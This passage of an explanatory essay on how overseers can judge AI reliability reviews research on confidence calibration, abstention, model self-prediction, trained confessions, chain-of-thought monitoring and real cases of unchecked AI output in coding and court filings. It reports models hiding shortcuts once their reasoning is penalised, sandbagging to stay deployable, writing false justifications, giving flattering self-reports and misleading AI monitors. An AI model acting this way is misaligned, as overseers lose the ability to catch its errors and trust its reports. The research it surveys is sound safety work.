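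After each round, the model subtracts *v* from the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) and moves *b* and *w* by a fraction of this error. Suppose the AI states 90%, *v* is 0.89, and the AI is wrong. The error is then 0 − 0.89 = −0.89. For people with the overconfident AI, the average fraction for baseline trust after a wrong answer was 0.46. Baseline trust therefore falls by 0.41, from 0.60 to 0.19, and the person now expects an AI that states 50% to be right about 55% of the time. Sensitivity changes similarly, but the amount also depends on the stated confidence. After 50 rounds, baseline trust in this group had fallen to −1.9, so they expected an AI that stated 50% to be right only about 13% of the time.

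Under the reversed pattern, people who learned ended with a negative *w*, so they trusted the AI less when it was more confident. The others ended with a *w* close to zero, because they had stopped following the AI's confidence but hadn't learned to interpret it in reverse.

Every step of this learning depends on feedback, so the model implies that *b* and *w* stay at their starting values if the manager never finds out whether a report was true. Li and Steyvers did not test people without feedback, but Jones and colleagues found that an assistant's record made no difference to people who never saw the right answers, which is consistent with this implication.

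Learning was also easier in the experiment than it would be in the manager's work, even if she had feedback. The AI's confidence separated its right and wrong answers almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.99. The AI also made enough mistakes to give each participant about 25 to learn from, whereas a system that is right 98% of the time would give the manager about one mistake in every 50 reports. She would do better to have her specialist check a random sample of the reports at each level of confidence and count how many are true.

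### When a less accurate system is more useful

*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) reports an earlier experiment showing that sensitivity can matter more than accuracy. Its 110 participants also judged which colour had the most dots, but here there was a right answer. Each participant worked with one of five AIs. They answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer. Without help, they were right about 55% of the time.

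| The AI's accuracy | The AI's AUC | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 78% |

The AI that was right only 55% of the time helped participants more than three of the AIs that were right 66% of the time, because participants could tell from its low confidence when to rely on their own eyes.

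This benefit requires the person to be able to do better than guessing without the AI. In Li and Steyvers's mathematical model, someone who can only guess should always follow the AI, so only the AI's accuracy matters. The manager seems to be in that position when the question is about security holes. But the model allows only two choices, her own answer or the AI's, and treats all mistakes as equally serious, whereas the manager can also ask for help or refuse a change.

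Suppose 900 of system C's 1,000 reports are true, but its confidence is unrelated to whether a report is true. Only 850 of system D's 1,000 reports are true, but the 300 to which it gives low confidence include 135 of its 150 false ones. If the manager installs every change, C is better, with 100 unsafe changes against D's 150. If a specialist can check 300 reports from either system, and checks the low-confidence ones from D, he will find about 30 of C's false reports and 135 of D's, leaving about 70 unsafe changes with C and 15 with D. Without a specialist, the manager could still refuse D's 300 doubtful changes. She would give up 165 safe changes to avoid 135 unsafe ones, which may be worthwhile if a security hole does far more harm than a delay. This assumes that somebody has tested D's confidence on changes with known outcomes.

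### Systems that decline to answer

Designers can have the system withhold a report when its confidence is low, so that the overseer doesn't have to decide whether to trust it. This is called abstention. System D could withhold its 300 doubtful reports, and about 98% of the remaining 700 would be accurate. The overall benefit depends partly on how withholding reports affects people's trust in the rest.

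In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people each make eight personal finance decisions. Some had an AI that always gave advice. Others had an AI that stayed silent on two of the decisions. The researchers told this second group that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, but they actually chose the silences at random. All the advice in both groups was sound, and nobody received feedback. The researchers counted how often people switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions, when both AIs gave advice.

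Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, acceptance was 53% with the abstaining AI and 38% with the other. Among everyone else it was 68% and 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People's accuracy at the start did not predict how they would react to abstention, so their reaction seems to have depended on how expert they felt. The self-rated experts also found the abstaining AI less tiring to deal with. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that constant advice tires such people because they have to keep weighing it against their own opinion.

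More acceptance was good here because the advice was sound. But the AI's silences changed how much some people relied on it, even though they contained no information about its accuracy. A vendor could produce the same effect with a system that chooses badly when to abstain. To find out whether a system abstains where it is more likely to be wrong, someone would have to make it answer the questions it had declined and check whether it made errors more often on those than on the rest.

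### People who stop saying "I don't know"

An overseer can also abstain, and on Carter's account a person who trusts deliberatively does well to do so when she could not trust aptly. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured how often people decline to answer when an AI's answer is available. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always say they didn't know. The researchers chose details their AI almost always got wrong.

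In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. In a repeat with prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. In another experiment, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 when AI was available, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

Paying people for correct answers and penalising wrong ones helped a little. When they gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and lost nothing for saying "I don't know", they asked the AI for advice less often and were right more often. In the experiment that reminded them of the stakes before every question, people with AI declined to answer 8% of the time, up from 2%, but people without AI declined 41% of the time under the same stakes. Showing the AI's answer automatically instead of letting people choose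 whether to see it made little difference, and with no money at stake they declined 1% of the time.

The participants were not necessarily foolish, since most people have seen AI systems answer many questions correctly, and nothing warned the participants that these questions were different. The researchers also found that some stronger models often answered most of the questions correctly. But an overseer is in the same position as the participants whenever her system meets a kind of task it handles badly. A fluent answer can make her forget that she can't judge the matter, even if she knew it before.

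### Whether people know when they are right

People who work with AI also misjudge how well they have done. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave people logic problems from the LSAT. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, reports results from the published version, which describes two studies with 246 and 452 participants. In the first study, using a language model raised scores by about 3 points, but participants overestimated their scores by about 4 points, even though the researchers had promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment (Aalto University, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*). Weak performers usually overestimate themselves the most, but with AI this pattern flattened or disappeared.

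People don't always err in that direction. Participants in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) slightly underestimated their scores on a short final test, whether or not their group had an AI assistant. The experiment also measured how well their confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.75 for the group without AI and 0.70 for the group with only the assistant, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Each average came from about 80 people, so a moderate loss could have gone undetected, but these results are not evidence that AI destroys people's sense of when they are right.

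A subtler danger is that the AI's confidence affects the user's own. Koch describes a randomised experiment by J. Li and colleagues in which people became surer of their own judgements when the AI expressed more confidence, and remained surer after the AI was gone. Feedback reduced the effect but did not remove it. This would make it harder for people without feedback to judge an adviser by comparing his answers with their own confidence, because their confidence would no longer be independent of him.

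An overseer usually has to judge the system's answers instead of her own. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people do this. Its 301 participants each read a language model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The study compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. With the models' ordinary explanations, the AUC of people's estimates was only about 0.59 to 0.60, while that of the internal confidence was between 0.75 and 0.78. The internal confidence therefore contained information about the models' mistakes that the explanations did not convey.

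Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.54 for long explanations, 0.57 for bare statements). The explanations ranged from a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" to about 100 words. Like the manager, most participants lacked expertise in the subject at hand. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

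Wording that matched the model's internal confidence did help, so that an answer began "I am not sure" when confidence was low. People's estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers calculated this by selecting suitable cases from responses they had already collected, so they did not test how people would react to a system that always spoke this way. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate, because they didn't know enough to replace the model's answers they doubted.

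## Tests of what AI systems say about their own behaviour

Besides stating its confidence in a single answer, an AI system can answer questions about how it behaves. The manager might ask how often it calls a change safe without running the tests, or whether it ran them on change 417. A reliable system and an unreliable one could give the same answers, so the answers aren't evidence of reliability until somebody compares them with what the system does. Researchers have made such comparisons and found that language models predict their own behaviour poorly but seem fairly good at reporting what they have just done.

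### Predicting their own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used nine evaluations of how language models behave. One measured demographic bias, one general capability, and one how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. The others covered exploiting loopholes in a task, misusing tools under pressure, lying under pressure, breaking policies while working as an agent (two evaluations), and harmful behaviour by agents. They tested twelve model configurations from six companies. Six were small or medium-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with step-by-step reasoning on and with it off.

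Each evaluation measures how often a model shows a behaviour under many conditions. In the test of giving up correct answers, for example, each condition is an exam subject, and the rate is how often the model gives in on questions in that subject. The researchers asked each model to predict its rates and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 means that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 means that the two were unrelated. The researchers left out cases where the measured rates were too noisy, or too similar to one another, for any predictor to do well.

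When the models had only a description of the situation, the average correlation was 0.04. Some models gave the same answer for every condition, which was counted as a correlation of 0. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would never give in on any subject. Showing a model its own measured rates on other conditions raised the average to 0.19, and showing it the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the rates.

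A model could also predict its own behaviour correctly without knowing anything specific to itself. If most models give in more often on law than on arithmetic, a model that has read about AI assistants might correctly predict the same of itself. Blandfort and Pawar therefore kept the information the same and changed who the question was about or who answered it.

| Information available | Prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
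|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model's, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model's, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured rates on other conditions | The model's, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's measured rates on other conditions | A separate model's, about the model | 0.28 |
| Exact test questions | The model's, about itself | 0.24 |
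| Exact test questions | The model's, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Exact test questions | Average of other models' predictions about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | Average of their rates | 0.53 |

When models saw the exact questions, they did about as well answering about "capable AI agents in general" as about themselves, and the difference between 0.28 and 0.24 could easily be due to chance. Other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behaviour better than its own predictions did, though part of that advantage may come from averaging, which removes some of the noise in single answers. In a separate check, a model's predictions correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models.

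These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, because no model would have distinctive behaviour to predict. That is nearly true of capability, where the same subjects tend to be hard for all models and only about 4% of the measurable variation was specific to a model. In the evaluations of agents breaking policies, the share was as high as 97%, and the models still predicted themselves badly. However, they saw only the start of each task, and a long interaction may be hard for anyone to predict from its opening. After the researchers allowed for how other models behave, self-predictions based on the exact questions still had a weak correlation of 0.12 with behaviour, which could reflect a little self-knowledge or just a good reading of the questions.

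The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted a rate for themselves that was on average 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. When the question was about capability, where a high rate is good, naming the model raised the prediction. Self-reports were also lower than the models' actual rates, by 19 points on average and by 42 points for misusing tools under pressure.

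The manager would therefore do better to ask her system how often a capable AI coding system skips the tests, rather than how often it does so itself. The answer should be at least as accurate and less flattering. But she could expect much the same answer from any vendor's system, so it wouldn't help her choose between two of them. She would learn more from measurements that others have made on similar systems.

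Larger models did not clearly do better. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation for the frontier models' self-reports was only 0.02 higher than for the smaller models', though the margin of error was wide enough to allow for a modest improvement. Companies have released stronger models since. The models also used only light reasoning in the tests, and a model that recognised a test might have behaved better than it would in ordinary use.

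One way to improve a model's reports about its own behaviour is to train it on records of that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models. The models learned to predict the kind of behaviour they had trained on, but not other kinds, and the training also changed the behaviour they had learned to predict. Suppose a system skips the tests on 30% of its code changes, and its developer trains it to answer "30%" when asked how often it does so. If the training lowers the true figure to 20%, the answer is out of date. The developer could measure and train again, but each round might change the figure.

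### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report on its own answers. When a special message asks for it, the model follows its answer with a second output, called a confession. The confession lists the stated and implied instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty. This score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats and then admits it keeps any reward it gained by cheating and earns another for the admission.

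Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they think training will usually favour honest confessions, even though the model that scores them doesn't have the ground truth and might be fooled. Suppose a programming task is so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Training then favours the trick. Denying the trick in the confession might also succeed half the time. But the model can easily point to what it did, and the scorer can easily check a specific admission. If the scorer accepts an honest confession more than half the time, training favours confessing honestly.

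In one experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak model to score both the answers and the confessions. They asked the model being trained for texts such as a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The scorer was bad at counting, and the trained model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of some other length. As training went on, the scorer caught fewer of the faulty answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure. This supports Barak and colleagues' argument, at least for a failure that anyone can verify by counting words.

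OpenAI's main result is an average false-negative rate of 4.4% across evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour. A false negative is a case in which the model fails to comply with its instructions and then doesn't confess. The rate is a share of all cases, not just of violations, so 1,000 answers would include 44 unconfessed violations. If the model broke its instructions in 500 of those answers, it confessed to about 91% of the violations, but if it did so in only 100, it confessed to 56%. The 91% is probably closer to the truth, since the researchers chose situations likely to produce violations. Still, the manager couldn't conclude from the 4.4% rate that her system would admit more than 95% of its failures.

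Confessions usually failed because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its own mistake. OpenAI presents this as good news because the failures were not attempts to mislead anyone, but it is only partly good news for the manager. The system may well disclose that it skipped the tests on change 417, but it can't disclose a security hole that it overlooked after running the tests and reading all the code.

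Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. They sorted the confessions by whether the model admitted the bad behaviour as a failure, mentioned it elsewhere, was unsure, left it out or denied it. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, the trained model was more likely to admit a failure outright and less likely to say it was unsure. Results got worse on one evaluation, which tested sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The model was told that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. It often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below the limit. An overseer who read such a confession would learn that the answers were wrong but might underestimate the model's ability.

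Critics doubt that the training made the model more honest. The model already confessed fairly well without it, and although the evaluations tempted it to misbehave, they gave it no obvious reason to lie about this afterwards. It may have improved by becoming more thorough, which would fit its shift from being unsure to admitting a failure. The word-count experiment partly addresses this doubt, because the model misled the scorer in its main answer but still became more candid in its confessions. However, it may also have become more careful about counting. Greater thoroughness would still be useful to the manager, but it would give her less reason than greater honesty would to expect a truthful confession from a system that gains by hiding something.

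The ML Safety Newsletter points out that using confessions to train away bad behaviour favours models that behave badly and conceal it, as well as models that behave well and admit their lapses. OpenAI tried to avoid this by keeping the reward for confessions separate from the reward for behaviour. A company that punished its system for every confessed shortcut would bring the problem back.

A confession works through a list of instructions, so it may leave out a problem that nobody thought to list. Barak and colleagues suggest that a model's written reasoning is more likely to reveal such problems. They also tested whether a second model could better detect what had influenced an answer, such as a hint in the question, from the confession or from the reasoning. The reasoning was more useful in many cases, though the confession helped in some. Most of these tests were not about wrongdoing,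 so they may understate what confessions can do.

### Why reporting may be easier than forecasting

Suppose the system has just called change 417 safe without running the tests. It can report this just by rereading its work, which is still available to it and contains no test results. Forecasting how often it will skip the tests next month would require knowing how it responds to hundreds of different changes, and it normally has no record of those responses. Similarly, a person may be able to say whether they have just interrupted someone but have little idea how often they interrupt people in general.

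Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the way language models work sharpens the difference between reporting a feature of one response and reporting a rate across many situations. A model produces text through many separate rounds of computation. A feature of one response can be present in the round that produces it, and training can teach the model to report that feature. A rate isn't present in any single round, because it consists only of how the model would respond to each situation if it came up.

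According to Barak and colleagues, a model that confesses may have a further advantage because it can draw on the internal computations it made while writing the answer, including those it never put into words. They had not yet tested whether this helps. If a model wrote equally good confessions for another model's work, that would suggest that its confessions about its own work rely only on the written record, and that an independent model could write them just as well. Similarly, in forecasting, a separate model made better use of a model's past rates than the model itself did.

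Other differences between the studies could explain the contrast. OpenAI had trained its model to confess, but most of the models that made forecasts had no training in predicting their own behaviour. The scores are also not comparable, because one is a correlation across conditions and the other is the share of violations that the model did not confess. A fairer comparison would have one model both forecast and confess the same behaviour.

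If the contrast is real, the manager can learn more from many small reports than from one general question. She could ask for a confession with each of the month's 1,000 reports and count how often the system admits that it skipped the tests. If it does so 120 times, and the admissions are true, it skipped the tests at least that often. An engineer can quickly check each admission against the record of what the system ran. He could also check a random sample of the other 880 reports, since the absence of an admission is much weaker evidence than an admission.

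### Training that rewards a convincing account

Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that a person or another model approves of, and approval can depend on how an answer looks. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training on human approval made a model's wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators. Later research has found similar effects in the chain of thought, the reasoning that models write before they answer. Many developers have another model monitor this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

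Early results were encouraging because models often stated their plans openly. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes models that wrote "Let's hack" before subverting a task. When OpenAI's researchers penalised such thoughts, most of the misbehaviour continued, but the models learned to hide their intentions. OpenAI therefore advised developers not to put strong pressure on the written reasoning of their most capable models.

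Google has since published figures on this effect in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026) quotes them in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the company's approach to safety for the new model. To estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's reasoning, Google analysed a small past run that didn't contribute to any released model. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

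If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of which the reasoning didn't mention, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. An overseer who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen the count fall from 89 to about 80 and concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions. Google's policy is not to train directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning, according to a passage from the same report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

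Developers have also accidentally let graders see models' reasoning during training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's discovery that some of its grader models could see reasoning they were not supposed to judge. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts in part of the training. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of training episodes for three of its models. OpenAI found no measurable effect on the grader's scores or on how much a monitor could learn from the reasoning. The reviewer found this result mostly reassuring, but noted that it could not rule out subtler damage. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one attempt in 1,000 and lost reward only then, it might have learned to stop mentioning the goal without changing the overall measures. The reviewer put the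 chance of something like this at roughly 3%.

Training can also make a model more open. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first taught models to acknowledge when a hint in the question had influenced them, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. They then trained the models in a setting that rewarded wrong answers if they followed a hint. By the end, 6% of responses took a shortcut that the reasoning didn't reveal, compared with 88% for models that hadn't had the first round of training. The improvement came from models admitting the influence of hints much more often, 94% of the time by the end. Like a confession, this warns an overseer, but someone still has to correct the answer.

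Models without such training often fail to mention hints they used. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes an Anthropic experiment from April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false arguments for those answers. Both models are old now, and the percentages may exaggerate the problem. Zaman and Srivastava found in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations labelled unfaithful counted as faithful by other measures.

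A persuasive account can also mislead an AI assigned to check it. The same article reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's work. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only what the other model had done, and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning. OpenAI, which published the figures, did not say how many records the comparison covered or why the monitor did worse. The institute points out that models from the same family may share blind spots. The reasoning may also have made the violations look justified. In other experiments, monitors that could read the reasoning caught problems they would otherwise have missed. Until somebody has tested whether the reasoning helps or hinders checks on her system, the manager might ask the engineer to look at what it did and form a view before he reads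 its explanation.

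## Surveys and cases from working use

An engineer who knows he should inspect a system's work before reading its explanation may still skip the inspection when he is busy. Surveys and usage records give some idea of what people do in their own work rather than in tasks set by researchers, though the figures are often weaker evidence than they seem.

### What people say they check

*Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI system that helps researchers write systematic literature reviews. The system pauses for the researcher to approve its search terms, choose the papers and validate the final report. After about 15 minutes with it, 63 people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, rated from 1 to 5 how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Twenty-two answered 4 or 5, 22 answered 3, and 19 answered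 1 or 2.

Islam and colleagues take the 22 high ratings to mean that about a third of the participants would accept the system's summaries unchecked. That may be too strong, because the question was about trust, a person can trust a system and still check it, and no participant completed a review or put their name to one. But participants had little chance in 15 minutes to find out whether the summaries were accurate, so it is unclear what a high rating could have been based on. Users can also pass each of the three checkpoints with a single click. Islam and colleagues suggest that, where an error would do the most damage, the system should make users open a cited source or confirm particular claims against it.

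For *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) asked scientists who write code to describe one recent task they had used AI for and how they had decided the result was acceptable. The answers date from the summer of 2025, and most came from American universities. The table gives the share of the 506 usable answers that included each kind of check. Many included more than one.

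| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a graph it produced | 16.2% |
| Compared the result with a known one | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked another person | 2.0% |

Running the code is sometimes enough of a check. Someone who asked for thicker lines on a graph can see whether they are thicker. But running the code is a poor check when it merges two sets of data, because it can lose a tenth of the records without producing an error message. O'Brien and colleagues think the important difference is between checks that stay within the exchange between the person and the AI, such as asking it to explain its code, and checks that bring in something independent, such as a hand calculation. One respondent made two small data files for which the right answer was obvious and ran the code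 on those. The manager could test her invoicing program the same way, using three orders she has totaled herself.

Respondents also rated how confident they were in their own evaluation of the AI's output. This confidence was almost unrelated to the number of checks they reported (a correlation of 0.05). It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI tool (0.33) and to their confidence that they could have done the task alone (0.30). More experienced programmers were more confident in their evaluations but did not report noticeably different checks. An overseer's feeling that she has checked a report properly may therefore partly reflect how much she already trusted the system, which would make it a poor basis for judging whether her trust is apt. However, the number of checks reported is a crude measure, since someone who wrote only "I ran it" may also have compared the output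 with what they expected.

People can also report checks they never made. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) quotes a ruling about a New York lawyer whose two briefs cited cases that did not exist. In a sworn statement, she said she usually checked case names and citations manually against legal databases. The judge concluded that she could not have done so here, because a manual check would have exposed each false citation immediately. He fined her $2,500. Anonymous survey respondents have much less reason to exaggerate than a lawyer facing a penalty, but they may still overstate how much they check because they know it sounds responsible.

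### What people approve

Usage records don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command on their computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

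An approval rate of 97% does not by itself show carelessness, because if 999 of every 1,000 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. Whether reviewers are careful depends on how they respond to the harmful commands, which Anthropic tested with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 89% of the same commands.

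Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, and the figures don't include how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. The testers were also working in a test environment, where none of their own code was at risk. But the stakes stayed the same throughout a session, so low stakes don't easily explain why people became less careful as it went on. Most testers could presumably have recognised the command as dangerous if they had read it attentively. In Sosa's terms, they may have had the skill but no longer been in proper shape to use it.

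Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes sense if people pay more attention to a few important decisions than to hundreds of routine ones. The 39% rejection rate for plans is consistent with that, although users may have rejected many plans because they wanted something different rather than because they had found a mistake. A user who leaves routine commands to auto mode relies on the tests of auto mode instead of judging each command herself.

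Experienced users supervise differently from beginners. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports earlier Anthropic data in which new users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often (9% versus 5%). They may have switched from approving every step to watching for problems, which could be better oversight. They may also have been giving it harder tasks.

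Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026) looked at 268 changes that AI agents wrote and that projects then adopted in July and August 2026. The projects' records show no human reviewer for 54.5% of them. The sample is small, and the person who asked for a change may have read it carefully without leaving a formal review.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the largest of these data sets, shows the limits of usage records most clearly. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A session counted as a verified success if a model that read the transcript judged it successful and found firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved work or the user's confirmation. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those by people in software occupations were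 verified successes, compared with 29% of those by everyone else.

The small gap seems encouraging for a manager who can't program. Knowledge of the subject mattered more than occupation. When the user seemed to be a novice at the task, 15% of sessions reached verified success, compared with 28–33% when the user's expertise seemed intermediate or higher. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert on a Python script for reconciling accounts. The manager's knowledge of invoices should therefore help her get a working invoice program. But a code change with a security hole can pass its tests, and confirmation from a user who can't read code adds only her belief that everything is fine. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't observe what happens to the code afterwards.

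### Invented citations in court

Legal work allows a check that these records lack, because anyone with access to a legal database can find out whether a cited case exists. Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and language models sometimes invent decisions with plausible names, dates and page numbers.

In June 2025, a lawyer for Affable Avenue, a company that toy makers had sued over trademarks, asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the claims. Two days later, a lawyer for another defendant sent him a list of the false citations in his brief. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), the court found that 14 of the 60 cases he had cited did not exist. He had AI review the brief three times but never checked the citations himself.

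Judge Katherine Polk Failla writes in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* that Affable's lawyer said he couldn't verify some citations because he had given up an expensive database subscription. When the court ordered him to justify himself, his response cited a real case for a quotation that did not appear in it. A few weeks later, he cited a nonexistent case in another brief. In February 2026, Failla struck out Affable's filings and entered judgment against the company. In October, the court awarded the lawyer who had reported the errors $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

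The lawyer's claim that he couldn't check the citations was a weak excuse, since he could have left out any he couldn't check. He also didn't need to check all 60 to discover a problem, because a random sample of ten would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one invented case. He used three rounds of AI review instead of searching for the cases, which needs no special judgement.

Discovering an error doesn't always make people check more carefully. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer in Louisiana whose clerk found invented quotations in a draft that Claude had written. The lawyer now had the feedback that people in many of the experiments lacked, but he asked Claude to correct the quotations and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the decisions cited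 or misrepresented them.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps a public database of court decisions that, with a few exceptions, found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. The database had 1,352 cases in the spring of 2026. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal technology company, reported 2,184 on 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) gives a total of over 2,293.

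We can't tell from these counts how often lawyers fail to check, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI. The rise could come from more use of AI, less care, or judges and opponents learning what to look for. The database also overrepresents the errors that are easiest to find. An opposing lawyer can discover in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but may need an hour to see that a real case doesn't support the point a brief cites it for.

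Courts have responded mainly by restating the lawyer's duty. Failla did not object to using AI for legal research, but she held that lawyers must read the cases they cite and confirm they are valid. Even if his account were true, Affable's lawyer would have broken the rules by submitting cases he hadn't read. Since June 2026, New York's state courts have had a model rule that individual judges may adopt. It requires anyone who uses AI in a filing to understand the tool's capabilities and limitations, review the filing carefully, and make sure it contains no fictitious cases. By signing, the person certifies that they have done so.

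A duty to check may be enough for invented cases, because every lawyer can already look them up. But Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, points out that reviewing a document can't reveal what it leaves out. If an AI system overlooks the one decision that binds the court, nothing in the brief shows the gap, and finding it means redoing the research. In Osano's terms, looking up a citation is a bounded check and looking for omissions is an unbounded one. New York's model rule also applies to people who represent themselves. They can look up a case name, but they may be no more able to spot a missing precedent than the manager is to spot a security hole.

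The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) says that how much a lawyer should verify depends on the tool and the task, and that a lawyer may check less if earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results. This is close to what Carter's second-order competence requires, but Williams argues that the necessary evidence doesn't exist. Published studies measure how often particular tools fail at one point in time, but not how serious the failures are or how likely a reviewer is to catch them. New York's bar association has conceded that independent benchmarks are unavailable. Williams concludes that legal institutions have substituted procedures such as training, checklists and signatures for evidence, and have left the measuring to those least able to do it. Legal aid offices, for example, are advised to track their own error rates.

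### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can sometimes accept an AI's work without knowing anything about the AI's reliability. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

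The theorem concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, they are

determinant = *ad* − *bc* and permanent = *ad* + *bc*.

For larger tables, both formulas have an enormous number of terms, but the determinant can be computed with a shortcut. The number of additions and multiplications the shortcut needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size. If VP ≠ VNP, the permanent has no such shortcut.

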